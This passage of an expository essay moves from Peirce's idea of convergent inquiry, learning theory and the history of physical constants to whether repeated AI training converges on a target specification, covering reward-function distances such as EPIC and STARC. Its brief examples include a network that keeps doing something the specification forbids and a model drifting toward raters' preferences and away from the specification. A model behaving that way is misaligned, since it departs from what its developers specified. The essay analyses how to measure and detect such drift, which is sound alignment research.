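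The reply also depends on the question, because stability is not always achievable. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) describes a borrower, Alice, who has agreed to keep enough collateral in an account, and a lender, Bob, who can check the balance at every step. Suppose Bob wants to know whether the account will dip below the agreed level at most once and then stay sufficient for good.

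If Bob's method converges in every case, he must eventually answer "yes" while the account stays sufficient. If the account then dips and stays low, he must eventually switch to "no". If it now recovers and never dips again, "yes" was right all along, so a method that is sure to end with the truth can require Bob to give up the right answer along the way.

Namachivayam's standard for such cases is instead to change one's mind as few times as possible. Bob needs at most three changes, from "yes" to "no", back to "yes", and to "no" for good if there is a second dip. This standard also rules out counterinduction in the raven problem, where ordinary induction never needs more than one change.

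### Peirce's urn

Peirce also considered an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls. We draw balls at random, putting each one back. We could draw 1,000 white balls in a row even if only 1 percent of the balls were white, so no method can guarantee the right answer in every possible series of draws.

Peirce therefore used the weaker standard that Skagestad applied to the speed of light. Under this standard, which statisticians now call consistency, a large enough sample will very probably give an estimate as close to the true value as we like. This again requires a distance between answers, although we already have one for proportions.

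In return, once the inquirer has chosen a margin of error and a probability, she can name a sample size large enough to meet them whatever the true proportion is, which she could not do with the ravens.

Lin presents "probably close" as a step down from "probably exactly right". For the urn, this step isn't necessary. The true proportion is a fraction, and we can list the fractions from 0 to 1 as 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and so on. After *n* draws, we guess the first fraction on the list that differs from the sample proportion by less than 1 divided by the cube root of *n*. The probability that this guess is exactly right tends to 1.

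Suppose 3/5 of the balls are white. After 1,000 draws the margin is 1/10, and the guess will almost certainly be 1/2 or 2/3, though the sample's own share will probably be much closer to the truth. After 8,000 draws the margin is 1/20, and the guess will almost certainly be 3/5. A method that is very likely to end up exactly right can therefore be further from the truth in the meantime than one that only gets close.

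We can't avoid using a distance between answers if the unknown could be any real number between 0 and 1, such as the chance that a bent coin lands heads. Any given number of tosses has only finitely many possible results, so a method can output only countably many numbers across all sample sizes. There are uncountably many real numbers between 0 and 1, so the method can never output most of them and can at best get close.

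Peirce's definition of the limit in 2.758, which Liszka quotes, uses only "greater" and "less". The limit is the one value that the observed shares never stop crossing. For any other value, the shares from some point on are all above it or all below it. This definition avoids measuring distances, but it does not help with theories, because they have no single order from smaller to larger.

### Hypotheses that evidence could verify

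Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, explain how evidence determines a topology. They start with a set of possible worlds and the evidence an inquirer might receive in each. Evidence verifies a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every world compatible with the evidence. A hypothesis is open if, whenever it is true, the inquirer will eventually receive evidence that verifies it.

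"Some raven is not black" is open, assuming that any non-black raven would eventually turn up. "All ravens are black" is closed because its negation is open, so evidence will refute it if it is false. It is not open, because no number of black ravens verifies it. Verification also fits the usual rule that only finite intersections of open sets must be open. If evidence would verify each of two hypotheses, it would eventually verify both, but verifying infinitely many could take forever.

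This topology does not depend on judgments of similarity. A sequence of worlds where the first white raven is the 10th, the 100th, the 1,000th and so on converges on the world where all ravens are black, because it takes longer and longer to tell the two kinds of world apart. The worlds in the sequence need not otherwise resemble the all-black world, since every raven after the first white one could also be white.

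Samples do not rule out statistical hypotheses in this way, so Genin and Kelly ask which hypotheses a test could verify with as small a chance of error as we like. They prove that, under mild conditions, exactly one topology has these hypotheses as its open sets. For a coin, this topology gives the usual notion of closeness between chances of heads, so the worlds where that chance is 0.5 + 1/2ⁿ converge on the world where it is 0.5 as n grows.

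This is the best reason so far for choosing a topology. Miller's translations do not affect the topology, because new words do not change what anyone could observe, but new kinds of evidence can change it. The topology applies to worlds, so it does not rank one false theory above another.

### Which questions can inquiry settle?

Some hypotheses are neither open nor closed, but inquiry can still settle them. "Exactly three ravens are white" combines "at least three", which evidence could verify, with "at most three", which evidence could refute. An inquirer can accept it when she sees the third white raven and reject it if she sees a fourth. Mathematicians call the overlap of an open set and a closed set locally closed.

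In 1996 Kelly characterized what inquirers can verify or decide in the limit from an infinite sequence of observations. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) proves that, for any question, some method settles on the right answer in every possible world if and only if the question has at most countably many answers and each answer is a union of countably many locally closed sets. Genin and Kelly also state this theorem.

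Listing all these locally closed sets, each of which belongs to one answer, shows why such a question is solvable. At each stage, the inquirer finds the first set on the list whose open part the evidence has verified and whose closed part it has not refuted, and she gives that set's answer. Any set listed before the first true one has either a false closed part, which evidence will eventually refute, or a false open part, which evidence will never verify. Either way, the inquirer eventually passes over that set for good. The list can be in any order, and her successive answers need not get nearer the truth.

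A question can be unsolvable, as in the following example, which has the same structure as one from Baltag and colleagues. Suppose an astronomer discovers stars one by one, so her evidence only ever establishes that there are at least as many as she has found. She wants to know whether the number of stars is finite or infinite.

If she keeps finding stars, she must eventually answer "infinite", say after the hundredth. But there may be only a hundred, so if no more turn up she must eventually switch to "finite". More stars could then turn up until she answers "infinite" again, then none until she answers "finite", and so on forever. The number of stars would then be infinite, but her answer would never settle. Gold used a similar argument to show that a learner who hears only correct sentences cannot always identify a language that might be any finite set of sentences or a particular infinite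 one.

Peirce was therefore wrong to promise the truth or an approximation to it "in regard to every question". No method is sure to find the true answer to this question, and because it has only two possible answers, nothing between them could count as an approximation.

The astronomer does better if she asks how many stars there are and always answers with the number she has found so far. If the number is finite, her answer is eventually exactly right. If it is infinite, she never holds the true theory, but her theories "exactly one", "exactly two" and so on converge pointwise to it, as we saw earlier.

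The theorem also leaves Quine's worry about ties in place, because no method can decide between two theories that agree about every possible observation.

### Learning by small changes

In *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) ask what people can learn if they follow something like Quine's maxim of minimum mutilation. They study the rule we earlier called natural revision, which moves only the most plausible worlds compatible with the latest observation to the top of the ranking.

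One of their examples has three possible worlds. Suppose a patient has infection A, infection B or both, and tests can detect an infection but never rule one out. The doctor initially thinks a single infection is more plausible than two, but the patient has both. When a test detects A, the doctor concludes that the patient has only A. When the next test detects B, the doctor switches to B alone, because that is the most plausible world with B. The diagnosis keeps switching for as long as the test results alternate.

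Starting with a different ranking does not help. If the doctor thinks having both infections is at least as plausible as having only A, she will never settle on "only A" for a patient who has only A. But a doctor who permanently rules out every world that conflicts with a test result can solve the problem easily. Once the tests have detected both infections, only one world remains.

Baltag and colleagues prove that this second method, called conditioning, can solve every solvable question if the inquirer starts with a suitable ranking. But the ranking may need to distinguish more possibilities than the question does, and it may have no most plausible world. For example, if evidence only gives upper bounds on a whole number, the inquirer must always prefer the largest number left, but there is no largest number before the first bound arrives.

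Minimal revision still works in many cases. Baccini and colleagues show that it can solve any problem in which the inquirer can eventually be certain of the answer. It can also solve any problem with finitely many possible worlds in which the absence of every observable property is also observable. If the tests could rule infections out as well as detect them, the cautious doctor would succeed with a suitable starting ranking.

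### Recognizing the final answer

An inquirer can converge on the truth without being able to tell that she has. Baccini and colleagues contrast learning in the limit with a stricter standard that allows her only one guess and requires her to be certain of it. She can meet this standard only if, for every possible world, some finite set of observations is true in that world and no other. In the raven problem, a single white raven makes it certain that not all ravens are black, but no number of black ravens makes it certain that all of them are.

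A limit on changes of mind sometimes lets an inquirer know he has finished. Once Bob has changed his answer three times, he knows he will never need to change it again. But if Alice's account never dips, he will answer "yes" forever without knowing whether he has finished. Without a limit on the number of dips, the question of whether the account will eventually stay sufficient is unsolvable, like the astronomer's question.

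Namachivayam thinks Bob can still have what the thesis calls inductive knowledge, a justified true belief that he will not have to give up, even about the unsolvable question. If the account dips only once, Bob can settle on the true claim that it will dip at most twice and then stay sufficient, which entails that it will eventually stay sufficient.

This is enough for Peirce's account of truth, which concerns what inquiry would settle on and does not require anyone to recognize when it has done so. But it does not let us know whether present science has already converged. A physicist whose theory has passed every test so far is like the inquirer who has seen only black ravens. She may already have the final answer, but further successes will not make her certain of it.

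## Do successive scientific theories converge, and on a single limit?

Measured constants seem to converge, although physicists have often been too confident in their latest values. It is harder to tell whether theories converge. Later theories usually predict more accurately, but things that exist according to one theory may not exist according to the next. Even if theories stopped changing, scientists might have settled on one of several that fit all the evidence equally well.

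### Measured constants

In 1983 an international conference on weights and measures fixed the speed of light at exactly 299,792.458 km/s and redefined the meter to fit. The figure came from the best measurements available at the time, so we can use it to check earlier measurements.

*Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis 2018) describes the American physicist Raymond Birge's 1929 review of physical constants. Birge picked out three measurements of the speed of light. Each has a "probable error", a margin that the true error has an even chance of exceeding.

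| Measurement | Result (km/s) | Distance from the 1983 value | Distance in probable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, with a rotating mirror | 299,796 ± 4 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Rosa and Dorsey, from a ratio of electrical units | 299,790 ± 10 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Mercier, from electrical waves along wires | 299,700 ± 30 | 92.5 | 3.1 |

If the margins were right, a miss as large as Mercier's would happen only about 4 percent of the time. Birge left out Mercier's result because he distrusted the theory behind it, and he adopted Michelson's value. He could not put a number on his distrust, but it led him to a good choice. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), who also discuss the speed of light, argue in *Uncertainty* that looking for sources of error is worthwhile even if it produces no numerical estimate.

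Between 1935 and 1941, however, several measurements agreed on a value about 17 km/s too low, which was further from the truth than the best figure available in 1929.

The Planck constant, *h*, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, was a worse case. Birge had results from six methods, and they agreed well. He combined them to get 6.547 ± 0.008, in units of 10⁻²⁷ erg-seconds. The value that physicists fixed by definition in 2019 is 6.626, so Birge was off by about ten times his probable error.

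All six methods used the charge of the electron, *e*, whose accepted value was then about 0.7 percent too low. In one method, *h*³ is proportional to *e*⁵, so this error alone would make *h* about 1.15 percent too low. Birge's combined value was 1.2 percent too low. The six methods led to the same wrong value because they shared a faulty input, whereas Peirce expected different methods to lead to one "destined centre".

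In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. They compared this with the overconfidence psychologists find when people estimate uncertain quantities. Physicists can calculate the random scatter in their readings, but they must use some judgment to estimate the effect of an unnoticed fault in the apparatus or the theory. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden remarked that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the estimated errors.

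In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 320 measurements of seven physical constants, including the speed of light, with one another instead of with a later accepted value. In about 22 percent of the comparisons, the measurements differed by more than twice their combined uncertainty, whereas a bell curve predicts 4.6 percent. In nearly 8 percent, they differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty, which should happen less than once in a million. Measurements made since 2000 showed no clear improvement in this respect.

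Some of these errors come from causes nobody had thought to check. For years, physicists at a particle accelerator near Geneva did not know that leakage currents from nearby electric railways were affecting their measurements. Expectations may also contribute, since Bailey found that physics measurements published close together in time are more likely to agree. But six experienced national laboratories had far fewer extreme disagreements when they compared physical standards such as length and mass, so better error estimates are possible.

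Peirce's basic sense of convergence relied on the law of large numbers, and these findings weaken that support. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the typical error to a tenth if errors follow the bell curve, but the same reduction takes about 270 measurements if extreme errors are as common as Bailey estimates for the constants. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the measurements share.

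Even so, Grégis shows that the recommended values of the Planck constant have drawn closer together since 1941, despite several jumps larger than the stated uncertainties. He notes that nobody can compare a measurement directly with the true value, because finding that value is the point of measuring. He suggests thinking of accuracy as something physicists achieve gradually by correcting errors. The constants support this view, which is close to Peirce's, fairly well, but they give less support for using it to judge how near the truth we are at any given time.

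### Newton and Einstein

We can also compare theories by the numbers they predict. In Newton's physics, a body of mass *m* and speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². In special relativity, with *c* for the speed of light, its kinetic energy is

(1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) − 1)*mc*² = ½*mv*²(1 + ¾*v*²/*c*² + ⅝*v*⁴/*c*⁴ + …).

The terms after the 1 in the last bracket give the correction to Newton's formula.

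| Speed | Newtonian energy (in units of *mc*²) | Relativistic energy (in units of *mc*²) | Newton's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01*c* | 0.00005 | 0.000050004 | 0.0075% |
| 0.1*c* | 0.005 | 0.005038 | 0.75% |
| 0.5*c* | 0.125 | 0.155 | 19% |
| 0.9*c* | 0.405 | 1.294 | 69% |

Newton's figure is still within 1 percent at a tenth of the speed of light, which is more than 100 times faster than any spacecraft has flown.

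The relativistic formula also has a limit in the strict sense. As *c* grows without bound, the energy at any fixed speed approaches Newton's value. The convergence is pointwise but not uniform, because however large *c* is, the relativistic energy is many times Newton's at speeds close enough to *c*. The limit is also the earlier theory, not the later one. This explains why Newton's physics worked so well, but it does not show that physics is approaching a final theory.

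The two theories also disagree about what the world is like, even at low speeds. In Newton's physics, two events are either simultaneous or not, whereas in special relativity this depends on the observer's motion. Suppose two observers pass each other at 30 km/s, about the speed of the earth in its orbit. At that speed, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by less than a millionth of a percent, yet the observers differ by about 53 minutes over which events one light-year away are happening now.

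General relativity adds another difference by replacing Newton's gravitational force with the curvature of spacetime. We cannot use a table of energies to measure how far apart a force and a curvature are. Counting concepts does not measure how close two theories' predictions are, because it puts classical and relativistic kinematics equally far apart at every speed.

### Laudan and Kuhn

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan published "A Confutation of Convergent Realism". Convergent realists hold that successful theories are approximately true, that their main terms refer to real things, and that later theories preserve earlier ones as limiting cases. They argue that this explains why science is so successful.

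Laudan replied with a list of theories that were successful in their day but whose main terms, we now think, refer to nothing. The list includes the phlogiston theory of burning, the caloric theory (which treated heat as a fluid) and the theory that light is a wave in an ether filling all space. The ether theory made a specific prediction that proved correct. In 1818 Siméon Poisson worked out that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory implied a bright spot at the center of a small disc's shadow. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

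Referring to real things doesn't guarantee success either. Atoms exist, but Laudan thought eighteenth-century atomic theories had little success. He also complained that realists had not defined approximate truth. Even on a rough understanding of the term, an approximately true theory might fail every test, because scientists might happen to test only the few things it gets wrong.

Laudan's argument about limiting cases bears most directly on convergence. He held that an old theory can be a limiting case of a new one only if the new theory gives a value to every quantity in the old one. Special relativity gives no value to a body's speed through the ether, since it has no ether. So the ether theory as a whole is not a limiting case of special relativity, although many old equations survive as approximations.

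Thomas Kuhn had made a related point in his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He agreed that Newton's mechanics improved on Aristotle's, and Einstein's on Newton's, as ways of solving puzzles. But he saw "no coherent direction of ontological development" in the sequence, meaning that the theories' accounts of what exists did not change in a steady direction. He thought that in some important respects general relativity is closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's. One may be that in both theories a falling stone moves naturally, with no force pulling it down.

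Kuhn's remark relies on a relation of nearness between theories, even though he used it to question whether theories approach the truth. The comparison also depends on how we formulate the theories. In the 1920s the mathematician Élie Cartan restated Newton's theory of gravity using curved spacetime and no gravitational force. His version makes the same predictions as Newton's but looks much more like Einstein's theory.

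Neither argument shows that science has no limit, because no finite record of abandoned theories or successes can settle whether theories converge. But Laudan's list does weaken the realist's evidence, because it shows that a theory can succeed while being badly wrong about what exists.

### What survives a revolution

In 1989 the British philosopher John Worrall answered Laudan with an idea from Henri Poincaré. He proposed that science gets the structure of the world right even if it is wrong about what has that structure. His main example is Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects. For light hitting glass head-on, they give

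reflected share = ((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))²,

where *n* is the refractive index, a measure of how much the glass slows light. For ordinary glass *n* is about 1.5, so the share is 4 percent. Fresnel derived his equations from vibrations in the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory yields exactly the same equations from electric and magnetic fields.

This is a real case of continuity, but Worrall acknowledged that equations rarely survive unchanged. More often, as with kinetic energy, they survive as approximations. We can then treat the theories as functions and measure how close their predictions are, but this leaves open whether there is an ether or a field.

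A claim about structure alone can also have very little content. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that if we say only that *some* relations with a given structure hold among things, our claim is true of any collection with enough members. To avoid this, we have to say which relations we mean, but then we are again making claims about what the world is like, and a later theory might reject them.

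Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos proposed a more selective realism, in which we believe only the parts of a theory that produced its successes. For example, Newton's calculation of the speed of sound gives about 280 m/s in air at 0°C, but the true speed is about 331 m/s. Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected the calculation by including the heating of air when a sound wave compresses it. His correction multiplies Newton's value by about 1.18, which gives the right answer. Laplace believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, but Psillos argues that the correction needed only the heating, which physicists still accept.

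If selective realists are right, science converges in the simple sense that later theories keep the claims responsible for earlier theories' success. Critics, including the philosopher Kyle Stanford, object that we identify those claims with hindsight. Many nineteenth-century physicists thought the ether was indispensable to the wave theory of light, since a wave seemed to need a medium. To test selective realism fairly, we would have to identify the claims responsible for today's theories' success now, then wait to see which ones later theories keep.

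### The argument from success

Realists often argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Colin Howson objected that this commits the base rate fallacy. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, explains the fallacy with a disease that affects one person in a thousand. Suppose a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive and only one will be ill, so a person who tests positive has only about a 2 percent chance of having the disease.

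Success might be a similar test of truth. Even if true theories always succeed and false ones rarely do, most successful theories could be false if true theories are rare enough.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann reply that we can learn something about how rare true theories are from how often theories succeed. Let P(*S*) be the probability that a theory in some field succeeds, P(*T*) the probability that it is approximately true, and *k* an upper bound on the chance that a theory that isn't approximately true succeeds anyway. Every successful theory is either approximately true or not, so P(*S*) cannot exceed P(*T*) + *k*. It follows that

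P(*T*) ≥ P(*S*) − *k*.

If 40 percent of the theories in a field succeed and *k* is 5 percent, at least 35 percent of all its theories are approximately true. Among the successful theories, the share is at least 35/40, or 87.5 percent. If only 5 percent of theories succeed, both minimums are zero.

Florian Boge doubts that we can apply a field's success rate to a new theory. He imagines weather forecasters in ancient Greece, some of whom have done fairly well, and says we would not trust a newcomer just because she also talks about the weather. Nyström argues that this objection does not undermine the logic of Dawid and Hartmann's argument. He agrees, though, that it is hard to decide what counts as a theory or a success, and that a field may have produced too few theories to estimate its success rate reliably.

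The reply to Howson seems sound, but it doesn't answer Laudan, whose list is evidence that *k* is not small. If *k* is 30 percent and the success rate is still 40 percent, the guaranteed minimum share of approximately true theories among the successful ones falls from 87.5 percent to 25 percent. The argument also takes "approximately true" for granted, so it cannot supply the "nearer than" that Quine found missing. A field could also keep producing approximately true theories without getting closer to the truth.

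### When the vocabulary changes

A sequence and its limit must belong to the same space. Once scientists replace their basic quantities, as they did with phlogiston, the old and new theories no longer share a space. We cannot say whether the sequence has a limit until we find a space that contains all the theories.

Putnam hoped that approximate truth might become a precise notion once revolutions in fundamental physics ended. Raïd and Belabas doubt that anyone could observe such an end, but they allow that we might reasonably agree to call our beliefs stable once it seemed absurd to suppose otherwise, and then define approximation within that agreement.

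But this gets Peirce's argument backwards. He wanted to show that the scientific method leads to stable beliefs, but he would have had to assume stable beliefs to define the approach to them.

Another option is to combine the vocabularies of all the theories into one large language. This works formally, but the result may be disappointing. Suppose the first theory includes the claim that a basic substance, *E*₁, exists. The second includes the claim that *E*₁ does not exist but *E*₂ does, the third that neither of those exists but *E*₃ does, and so on forever. Each theory contains no claims about substances introduced in later theories.

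In the combined language, this sequence has a limit. Each theory contains a denial of every substance that earlier theories introduced, so the limit contains a denial of every substance ever proposed. Under Kelly's topology, which keeps theories with different basic quantities apart, the sequence has no limit. Neither result gives the account of reality that Peirce wanted.

Sometimes a word stays the same while its meaning changes. In relativity, a body has a rest mass, which is the same at every speed, and it can also have a relativistic mass, which increases with speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, the two differ by about 0.5 percent. Newton's "mass" behaves partly like each. In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field argued that there is no fact about which one Newton referred to. If he is right, even a combined language would not have a single correct translation of Newton's claims about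 mass. The earlier result that translation preserves limits applies only between languages that can express the same things, so it does not help here.

### One limit, several or none

Suppose all these problems were solved and science settled permanently on one theory. Quine thought that many different theories might still fit all possible observations equally well. For example, Newton believed in absolute space, but his laws make the same predictions whether the solar system is at rest in it or moving through it at any constant velocity. Each velocity we could assign to the solar system therefore gives a rival theory with the same predictions.

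Tests can sometimes be found to distinguish rivals like these. In the nineteenth century, many physicists thought of the ether as being at rest and expected the earth's motion through it to affect measurements of light. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for such an effect in 1887 and found none. Combining Newton's laws with a theory of light had made an untestable difference testable. But Quine was thinking of total systems of the world, which already include every theory we might combine them with.

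Two systems that look very different can also turn out to be equivalent. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger argued that this was true of his wave mechanics and Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics. As Raïd and Belabas explain, Quine counted two systems as genuine rivals only if no translation between them preserves their structure. Even if we have not found such a translation, we can never be sure that none exists.

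In a 1975 article, Quine responded to the possibility of a genuine tie by recommending "a frank dualism", in which we accept that there are two systems and that it makes sense to call a sentence true only within one system or the other. In *Pursuit of Truth* he distinguished an ecumenical response, which counts both systems as true, from a sectarian one, which counts only our own as true. If the systems contradict each other, the ecumenical response is to treat the disputed words as different words with the same spelling. Quine thought a sectarian could still switch to the other system and view the world from there.

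A tie between limits is different from having no limit. Let *A* and *B* be theories that make the same predictions but disagree about what exists, and let *C* be a theory that makes different predictions. We can define pointwise convergence using all sentences or only sentences about observations.

| Sequence | Using all sentences | Using only observations |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, *A*, *A*, *A*, … | Converges on *A* alone | Converges on both *A* and *B* |
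| *A*, *B*, *A*, *B*, … | No limit | Converges on both *A* and *B* |
| *A*, *C*, *A*, *C*, … | No limit | No limit |

The sequence that alternates between *A* and *C* does not converge under either definition, because scientists never settle on what to expect. If they alternate between *A* and *B*, they always know what to expect, but they never settle on what exists. If we use only observations, the topology is not Hausdorff, which is why two of the sequences have two limits. If we use all sentences, the topology is Hausdorff, but one community could still hold *A* forever while another holds *B*.

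More evidence would not help the two communities agree. In *Bayes and Beyond*, Hellman (2022) finds that the underdetermination of theories seriously limits where the theorems on merging of opinions apply. Suppose every observation has the same probability under theory *A* as under theory *B*. One person gives *A* a probability of 0.75 and *B* 0.25, and another does the reverse. They will agree on the probability of every future observation, but after a million observations they will still give *A* probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

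Raïd and Belabas think Peirce might have accepted convergence on more than one limit. Many of his writings assume a single final opinion, but he was also an empiricist who wanted to accept whatever the scientific method produced. If it produced two final theories, he might have accepted both, since a sequence that converges on several limits still converges. They add that he would then have had to revise our ordinary assumptions about what exists.

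That would be a large concession, because Peirce defined the real as what the final opinion represents. One way to concede less is to keep only the sentences that all the final theories share. These sentences form a theory, since anything that follows from them belongs to every final theory. This theory would include all the shared predictions but leave open every question on which the final theories disagree, including much of what Peirce hoped we would learn about reality through inquiry.

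## Can repeated training converge on a target specification?

We can prove that repeated training converges in some simple cases, but the proofs don't guarantee that it converges on the specification, which states how the AI system should behave. Developers have an advantage over Peirce because they can sometimes write down the target before they start and then measure how far a system is from it. They still have to choose a measure that reflects what they care about.

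### What might converge

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on some data. Over many rounds of training, the parameters, the loss, the network's behavior (the output it gives for each input), or its agreement with the specification might converge, and one can converge without the others. For example, if the loss doesn't penalize something the specification forbids, the loss and behavior can both converge while the network still does it.

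The distance between two sets of parameters is easy to calculate but can be misleading. For example, a network might have one input, *x*, and two hidden units, which are intermediate steps between input and output. Each unit multiplies *x* by a number *w* and replaces any negative result with 0. The network then multiplies each unit's result by another number, *a*, and adds the two products. The last column of the table gives the distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in parameters.

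| Network | First unit (*w*, *a*) | Second unit (*w*, *a*) | Output for 10 | Output for −10 | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2 | −1, 5 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Units swapped | −1, 5 | 1, 2 | 20 | 50 | 5.1 |
| One parameter changed | 1, 2 | −1, 4 | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| Halfway between the first two | 0, 3.5 | 0, 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Swapping a network's hidden units moves its parameters a long way but leaves every output the same. The network with parameters halfway between the original and the swapped version behaves like neither. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all with the same behavior. As in Miller's argument about weather vocabularies, the distance between two networks depends on how we describe them, but here we have a good reason to prefer describing them by their behavior, because the specification describes behavior.

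Parameters can also change forever without affecting behavior. If the first unit has *w* = *n* and *a* = 2/*n* in round *n*, the network's outputs never change, but *w* grows without bound.

Even if a model's parameters converge, its choices may not. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its score for refusing is higher than its score for complying. If the score for refusing is higher by 1/*n* when the round number *n* is even and lower by 1/*n* when *n* is odd, the scores converge to a tie, but the model alternates between refusing and complying forever.

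We could instead compare a model with the specification by the share of requests it handles wrongly. This is a pseudometric, like the share of mistakes in a theory, and it depends on which requests we count. A model that goes wrong once in a million requests is very close to the specification by this measure, but it still gives a thousand bad answers a day if people send it a billion requests daily. Pointwise convergence is also a weak guarantee. Each request might eventually get the right response from every later version of the model, even though every version that anyone uses mishandles some requests.

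### Distances between reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward we expect it to collect, with later rewards counting for less.

If the specification is a reward function, subtracting it from a learned reward function can be a misleading way to compare them, because doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing which policies are better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), on inferring rewards from behavior, notes that measuring differences between reward functions informatively is not straightforward. It allows a pseudometric rather than requiring a metric, because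 we may want to count different reward functions as equivalent.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change of this kind. We give each state a number, its potential, and add the following to the reward for each transition:

discount × potential of the new state − potential of the old state.

Suppose a delivery robot's rewards are multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay, and the doorway has a potential of 4 while every other place has 0. Reaching the doorway then adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the robot's reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 4, which is discounted to 3.6 because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so the potential adds no incentive to visit the doorway.

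*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), by Adam Gleave and colleagues, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores these changes. It first puts each reward function into a standard form in which any shaping cancels out. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardized functions and converts it into a distance:

distance = √(1 − ρ) ÷ √2.

For example, suppose that there are three equally weighted transitions and that the target's standardized rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

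| Learned rewards, standardized | Correlation with the target | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 15, 25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 |

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that the EPIC distance between two reward functions is zero if they differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale factor. Gleave and colleagues proved that this distance limits how much reward we can lose by using the best policy for the wrong reward function. In their experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true one predicted how well policies trained on it would do, even in new environments.

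*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's first step evaluates a learned reward function outside the data it was trained on, where its values may be inaccurate. The distance can then reflect errors about transitions the system would never encounter.

*STARC* (2023), by Joar Skalse and colleagues, presents a family of distances that treat two reward functions as equal exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 10 for the first state and 0 for the second gives the same expected return as 5 for both, so STARC treats them as equal. EPIC generally doesn't, because it ignores how likely each transition is. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version of STARC that also divides each standardized reward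 function by its overall size.

STARC comes with a guarantee about lost reward. Let *J* be a policy's return under the target reward function, and suppose the learned reward function rates policy *B* at least as highly as policy *A*. Then

*J*(*A*) − *J*(*B*) ≤ *U* × (highest *J* − lowest *J*) × distance,

where *U* is a constant for the environment. If *U* were 2 and the distance 0.05, switching from *A* to *B* could lose at most 10 percent of the gap between the best policy and the worst.

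Conversely, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant, *L*, times the same gap and the same distance. Learned reward functions therefore converge on the target in this distance exactly when the worst possible loss tends to 0. This is a good reason to choose this distance, and reasons of this kind were hard to find for distances between theories.

Requiring both guarantees still doesn't single out one distance. Skalse and colleagues show that any two distances with both guarantees agree up to constant factors, so they have the same convergent sequences. But they can rank two reward functions differently. If the factors are one half and two, for example, one distance could put two reward functions at 0.10 and 0.12 from the target while another puts them at 0.20 and 0.06. Translations between languages likewise preserve limits but may change rankings.

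We can only use these distances to measure how far a learned reward function is from the target if we have the target as a reward function. Researchers have one in simulations, where they write the true reward themselves. If the specification is a written document or what people intend, someone first has to turn it into a reward function, and may get it wrong. Without a target reward function, we can still measure how much the learned reward changes from one round to the next, which helps us find out whether it is converging, but not whether it is converging on the target.

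### A limit that misses the target

The contraction theorem, which the Polish mathematician Stefan Banach published in 1922, gives a condition for repeated steps to converge. Let *g* be the rule that turns one state into the next. If there is a number *k* less than 1 such that

distance(*g*(*x*), *g*(*y*)) ≤ *k* × distance(*x*, *y*)

for every *x* and *y*, then exactly one state stays the same under *g*, and repeating *g* from any starting point converges on that state. The space must also be complete, which means roughly that it has no gaps where a limit should be.

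Suppose a specification asks for answers that average 200 words, but the people who rate the answers prefer 300. Each round of training moves the model's average length halfway to 300, so *k* is 1/2. A model that starts at 100 words goes to 200, 250, 275, 287.5 and so on. It meets the specification after one round, and every later round takes it further away. The theorem applies, but its conditions don't include a target, so we can't use it to show that 300 is the wrong limit.

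The theorem lets us judge how near a process is to its limit without knowing the limit. The remaining distance is at most *k*/(1 − *k*) times the latest step. After the step from 250 to 275, the model is at most 25 words from its limit, which in this case is the exact distance. Small steps alone are not enough, as we saw with the sums 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯. We need to know that *k* is less than 1, which is hard to establish for a large neural network.

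### When a model changes its own data

A model's predictions can affect the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank charges people more because it expects them to default, the higher payments may cause more defaults. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, studies what happens when someone repeatedly retrains a model on the data that its last version produced.

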